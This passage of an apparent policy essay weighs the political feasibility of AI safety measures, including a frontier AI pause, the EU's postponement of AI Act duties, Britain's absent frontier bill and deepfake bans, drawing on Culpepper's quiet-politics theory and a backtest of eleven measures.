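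The argument is persuasive about the direction of change but not its speed. A range from 3 to 60 leaves governments with anything from a few years to almost no time. A pause could also become easier if, for example, better monitoring devices appeared or further incidents made rival governments fear the technology more than they fear each other. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections under the START nuclear treaties despite deep distrust, although he doubts today's leaders would agree to anything similar for AI.

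He recommends measures well short of a pause. Governments would track AI chips, develop ways to monitor them, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, and require companies to report what their models can do. Some of this already has support in Washington. The chip export limits proposed for the defense bill, which Amodei backed in November, include closer tracking of chips sold abroad. A legislator who opposes a pause could vote for chip tracking to keep advanced chips out of China, and in doing so make a later pause easier to verify. By contrast, Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) calls for prohibiting superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning.

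### The case against a pause

Many objections to a pause are about whether it would be good, and would still apply if Congress could pass one tomorrow. Grace collected several, including that a pause could delay medical advances and protection against other catastrophes, and that it might slow the most careful companies and leave reckless ones in the lead. The second objection is strong against voluntary or unilateral pauses, but much weaker against a pause that covers everyone and can be verified by inspectors.

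Another objection is that a pause could make later progress more sudden. Chips and ideas would accumulate while training stopped, and developers might use them all at once when it resumed. Safety researchers may also learn most from studying models only slightly weaker than the dangerous ones, which they couldn't do if development had stopped years earlier. Barnett's plan would limit the accumulation by restricting research and tracking chips, but these measures would interfere with far more than a few training runs. The objection is also weaker against a short pause just before models reach a dangerous level of ability, but regulators would have to identify that level, and Barnett doubts that they can.

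Some opponents of a pause take its political prospects seriously enough to recommend concessions. *Regulate AI now—or else?*, published in Faster, Please!, a newsletter that favors faster technological progress, discusses an essay by a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment who argues that the industry's hands-off approach to regulation is "on borrowed time". The scholar wants supporters of AI to accept moderate guardrails before a panicked public demands a pause. The newsletter itself argues for keeping calm. The scholar may be exaggerating the chance of a pause to win support for moderate rules, but in 2023 the prospect of one would hardly have frightened anyone in the industry.

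## Which safety measures end up being implemented?

A politician who accepts moderate guardrails to avoid a pause still has to choose some. Someone then has to settle the wording, set a starting date and make companies comply. Most bills are never chosen. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *GPS-BENCH*, a test of how well language models forecast the results of AI policy, counted 558 federal bills about AI since 2015, of which 14 became law. (Congress also passes AI rules as parts of larger bills, which a count like this can miss.)

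The table follows a measure through four stages. The levels of attention are rough judgements, since they vary a lot from law to law.

| Stage | What people decide | Usual public attention | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Which proposal gets a vote | High after an incident or near an election | Members of Congress introduced several bills after the Hugging Face intrusion |
| Drafting | Thresholds, exemptions and penalties | Low | New York cut the RAISE Act's maximum fines by 90% after the legislature had passed it |
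| Entry into force | Starting dates and technical standards | Low | The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI |
| Enforcement | Whom to investigate and punish | Very low until something goes wrong | The EU can now fine developers of general-purpose models |

Campaigners can fill a street to demand audits, but few people will turn out over the legal definition of an auditor.

### Quiet politics

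Business often does well when few people are watching. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied rules on corporate control in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and found that organized managers largely got to make them. The book's last chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2012), sums up the argument: "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

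Voters can follow only a few issues. Culpepper (2021) argues in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* that voters influence a government only when it thinks they are paying attention. On other issues, politicians lose little by deferring to people who know the subject, many of whom work for the companies concerned. Governments send technical questions to expert committees, and firms appoint many of the members. Journalists who need an explanation or a quote often call the same firms. Culpepper concludes that managers owe their influence to this deference and to their lobbying capacity, not to campaign donations.

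If he is right, an AI company could lose an election fight over audits and still largely decide what an audit measures. Legislators would ask its engineers for advice because few outsiders know how its models work, and few voters would notice.

A scandal can quickly weaken business's influence over regulation. *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of Culpepper's book, gives the example of accounting firms' conflicts of interest, which were a dull technical matter until the energy company Enron collapsed. Working quietly then stopped being effective for business, and Congress limited the consulting work that auditors could sell to companies they audited. An AI auditor's failure to catch a dangerous flaw in a client's model might have a similar effect.

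However, business sometimes wins even when the public is paying attention. Culpepper describes Swiss popular votes in which companies lost on immigration and executive pay but won on an inheritance tax. Business was united each time, so unity can't explain the difference. In the tax campaign, business associations said the tax would kill small and medium-sized firms, which probably won more sympathy than defending executives' pay. American opponents of AI rules make a similar appeal when they warn that the rules would hurt startups.

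Other organized groups can use quiet politics too, as Danish trade unions do. AI safety researchers who advise a ministry also depend on politicians' deference to experts. Morgan and Ibsen (2021) stress in *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business* that people create salience, rather than it being built into a policy area. Campaigners can therefore draw public attention to a definition or a starting date, if they notice it in time.

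Culpepper developed the theory from company law, so it may not hold for AI. If AI rules regularly became stricter after the press lost interest in them, that would count against the theory.

### A backtest of eleven measures

Le and colleagues rated eleven AI measures on how much the public cared about the problem (salience, from 0 to 1) and how much the measure would cost industry. They then checked which ones governments had adopted.

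| Measure | Salience | Cost to industry | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or disclosure rule for election deepfakes | 0.85 | Low | Yes |
| Ban on AI-made intimate images without consent | 0.85 | Low | Yes |
| Ban on AI voices in robocalls | 0.80 | Low | Yes |
| State law against AI discrimination | 0.55 | Medium | Yes |
| Executive order on AI safety | 0.50 | Medium | Yes |
| Binding transparency for general-purpose models | 0.50 | High | Yes |
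| Ban on facial recognition | 0.53 | High | No |
| Comprehensive federal AI law | 0.50 | High | No |
| Voluntary company commitments, made binding | 0.50 | Low | No |
| Licensing and liability for frontier models | 0.40 | High | No |
| Binding frontier law in a pro-innovation country | 0.40 | High | No |

All three measures with high salience and low cost passed. Four of the five costly measures failed, and Le and colleagues describe this group as ones that experts favored but the public cared less about. The average salience was 0.68 for adopted measures and 0.47 for the others, and both averages follow from the ratings:

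(0.85 + 0.85 + 0.80 + 0.55 + 0.50 + 0.50) / 6 ≈ 0.68

(0.53 + 0.50 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.40) / 5 ≈ 0.47.

The ratings are open to doubt. Le and colleagues based salience on polls from the Pew Research Center and the AI Policy Institute, and list figures for worry about deepfakes, scams, job losses and bias, but none of these figures explains the salience rating of 0.40 for frontier rules. Worry is also different from salience. The paper does not identify who rated cost. If the authors did, they probably knew which measures had passed, and people can easily remember a successful measure as a low-cost one.

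Even with perfect ratings, eleven cases would support very little. If salience had nothing to do with adoption, the chance that the three most salient measures would all be among the six adopted is

6/11 × 5/10 × 4/9 ≈ 0.12,

or about one in eight. All three also concern fake images or voices, so they are not really independent cases. Without them, the adopted measures average 0.52, which is barely above the 0.47 for the rest. Cost alone separates the cases fairly well, since five of the six measures with low or medium cost passed, compared with one of the five costly ones.

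The backtest can't test Culpepper's theory either, because none of the eleven measures was both costly and highly salient. In such cases, companies have a strong reason to resist, and public attention might overcome their resistance. The backtest comes from an earlier system that Le and colleagues document in an appendix, and they say they do not present it as a result of the current paper.

Le and colleagues' main tests suggest that a measure's chances depend heavily on where it is proposed. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, a forecast based only on a measure's jurisdiction scored 0.86, while a language model given information about the bill scored 0.80. Giving the model information about events leading up to the bill raised its score to 0.89. The one costly measure that passed in the backtest came from what they call a "regulatory union", and they attribute its success to a strong regional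 culture of regulation.

### The European Union's delay

The EU postponed some rules in its AI Act before they took effect. The law entered into force in August 2024, but its duties begin in stages. Rules for many high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, were due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them as part of a "Digital Omnibus", a package of changes to several digital laws. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that legislators separated the AI part from the rest and fast-tracked it so that the new dates would take effect before the old ones arrived. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the change entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the original start date.

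The same law delayed the deadlines for high-risk systems and banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material and sexual deepfakes made without consent, according to MLex's *EU legislative package to simplify AI rules to come into force* (2026). Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators, called banning "nudification" apps a key part of Parliament's mandate, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists start dates of December 2, 2026 for the ban, and December 2027 and August 2028 for the postponed duties. The ban, which covers a harm people can easily picture, will therefore take effect at least a year before the high-risk rules.

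Some concessions were much harder for the public to see. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the law exempts machinery from direct application of the AI Act, although the Commission can add AI safety requirements under separate machinery rules. The Commission must also advise companies in certain regulated sectors on how to comply with as little burden as possible.

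Pressure for looser rules came from several sources. Four months before the Commission's proposal, Helberger, Morosoli and colleagues (2025), in *Governments Want to Ease AI Regulation for Innovation, But Do Citizens Agree?*, attributed the EU's change of course partly to the Trump administration and a handful of large technology companies. But they added that Europe has a strong technology lobby of its own, and that France and Germany wanted a more business-friendly approach. The delay was also part of a wider simplification effort. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release on the Council's final approval, lists ten packages, on subjects from farming to defense, that followed a call by EU leaders. Apart from this pressure, the technical standards that companies were meant to follow were late.

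Helberger and colleagues report that people surveyed in six countries in 2025 did not favor deregulation or unchecked AI innovation. Since the survey came before the proposal to delay the deadlines, it can't show that people opposed the delay. Many may not have known that the deadlines existed, which is roughly what Culpepper's theory would predict.

The 2025 attempt to block state AI laws in the United States failed after a heated public fight. The EU's delay was a smaller concession and seems to have attracted much less public attention, although it postponed duties that legislators had already enacted.

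The EU left some obscure rules intact. Duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus also expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. The EU may have kept these rules partly because the cost of the strictest ones falls on a few companies, most of them American, whereas the high-risk rules would impose costs on many ordinary European employers and manufacturers.

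The Commission can fine companies, but it may not use that power. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA, warns that without more political attention, the AI Act could bring no meaningful penalties even for plain violations. He points to weak enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. He also cites a count by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which found that 84 of 97 senior Commission meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. The count doesn't show whether the meetings changed anyone's mind. He also acknowledges a conflict of interest, since his organization does the kind of advocacy he wants people to fund. Still, an official deciding whether to fine a company will hear mostly from that company unless someone else is following the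 case.

### Britain's missing bill

Labour won a large majority in Britain's 2024 election, so the government could probably pass a frontier AI law if it wanted to. Labour's manifesto had promised, in the same sentence, binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models and a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. In 2025, Parliament made it a crime to create such deepfakes, but the government's AI update of September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law.

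In a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72% of UK respondents said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, so public hostility to regulation is not the obstacle to implementing safety measures. However, we can infer little from this answer about how much AI regulation matters to people compared with other issues.

LabourList's opinion piece *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast* argues that limiting AI development could leave Britain, which depends heavily on American technology investment, without a voice in Washington or San Francisco. Ministers who believe this might drop a bill without any company threatening them, which would be an anticipated reaction. Instead of limits, the piece suggests spreading AI's economic gains and protecting workers. It also warns that public pressure is likely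 to make policy more reactive to the public mood.

Labour's caution also fits a wider pattern among governing parties. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, analyzed about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. They used language models to find speeches about AI and work and to classify the responses speakers proposed. Of these responses, 55.2% were to enable or invest in AI and 21.8% were to regulate or restrict it. Parties in government favoured enabling AI more than opposition parties did, even after accounting for party family, country and year. Speeches about AI and work were still less than 1% of the total in 2026. The study doesn't cover frontier safety, but it suggests that a party may become less interested in restricting AI once it is responsible for economic growth.

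The absence of a British bill is weak evidence that frontier AI regulation is infeasible. A government with a large majority controls most of Parliament's timetable, so the main obstacle is its own unwillingness to try.

### Visible harms first

Legislators in all three places acted on sexual deepfakes before they acted on many of the controls proposed for frontier models. The US Congress passed the Take It Down Act in 2025, with only two votes against it in the House. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them. At the end of 2026, Congress had still not voted on federal bills on audits of frontier models. Local campaigns against data centers also won restrictions, but these don't apply to the models inside.

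Deepfake bans have advantages besides public attention. A deepfake has an identifiable victim, and legislators can ban it without deciding how to measure a model's capabilities. Large AI companies also lose little revenue from a ban. Contestation may help put a ban on the agenda, but we can't tell from its success whether public attention or the low cost to companies mattered more.

Low cost does not seem to be enough to get a safety measure implemented. The CeSIA essay describes screening orders for synthetic DNA, which is meant to stop people from obtaining dangerous pathogens, as relatively cheap. According to the essay, even the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentioned this measure, but governments still don't require it. Few voters have heard of it, and no one can identify a victim it would have saved.

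People who worry most about catastrophic risk often think public pressure is aimed at the wrong problems. The CeSIA writer thinks most decision-makers are busy with bias and deepfakes while companies race towards superintelligence. He says a recent G7 meeting made child safety its main AI concern and left loss of control out of its ministerial declaration. His team searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI and found that 518 mentioned "cyber", 32 mentioned biological risks and one mentioned "takeover", though a word search will miss groups that describe the same risks differently. If politicians have limited time for AI, each hearing on deepfakes might replace one on audits, and a politician who has banned deepfakes can claim to have dealt with AI.

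The reply is that governments learn by regulating something. An agency that enforces a deepfake ban has to hire investigators, obtain information from reluctant companies and defend its decisions in court. Legislators find out whether voting for an AI rule hurts them politically. A later law on frontier models could then build on an existing office. McNamara made the related point that the nudification ban gives authorities tools to act against providers that don't deal with abusive systems.

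How much of this capacity carries over depends on who enforces the first law. British police can investigate a person who makes a sexual deepfake without dealing with an AI developer. A dedicated AI regulator would gain more useful experience, but it would still need new specialists, because testing whether a model would help design a pathogen takes expertise that few people have, unlike testing whether an app removes clothes from a photograph. The reply is more convincing for legal powers than for technical skill. Comparing countries could test the reply. If it is right, countries that gave early AI rules to a specialized regulator should find it easier to enforce frontier rules later.

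### Adoption and effect

A measure can also pass because it asks for very little. Le and colleagues try to separate the two by multiplying a measure's chance of adoption by a rating of how well it would work. Language models playing the parts of interested groups supplied the chances, and the ratings were 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Voluntary company commitments scored

0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17,

because companies would readily agree to them but nobody could enforce them. The White House accord of September 2026 has the same weakness. A frontier license scored

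0.08 × 0.8 ≈ 0.06,

because it would work well but had little chance of passing. A disclosure rule for election deepfakes scored 0.58, or nine times as much as the license.

These scores don't account for how much harm each measure could prevent. If the harm a license addresses is more than nine times as large as the harm the other measure addresses, the license has the higher expected value even though it is less likely to be implemented. The inputs are too speculative to settle which measure is better, but the comparison shows why a campaigner might reasonably pursue a measure that will probably fail.

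Le and colleagues also describe how an enacted rule could have no effect. If developers must report serious incidents to a public authority that has no power to stop them, a company can file its report, leave the harmful system running and still comply fully. Lowering the reporting threshold would give the authority more information but no power to act on it. Letting the authority suspend the system would fix this, but it would also give companies more reason to oppose the bill.

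Weak checking and enforcement have undermined rules in other fields. Le and colleagues classified the main failure that official inquiries identified in each of eleven cases. The main failure was a lack of verification in four cases, including the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the British Post Office's faulty accounting software, and a lack of enforcement in three, including the 2008 financial crisis. They chose the cases themselves, so the proportions don't show how often laws fail in these ways.

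A rule that requires only what some companies already do can still be useful. The CeSIA essay cites ratings by SaferAI, an organization that assesses companies' risk management, in which the best company scored 35%. A company that adopted every best practice in the industry would score 59%. A law that required the best practice in each area could therefore produce a large improvement without any new techniques, as long as someone checked compliance.

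To measure a law's effect, researchers would have to compare what companies did before and after it and estimate what they would have done without it. The number of published safety plans is a poor measure because several companies published them before any law required it. Better evidence would be a company delaying a release or adding a safeguard because an auditor or regulator objected.
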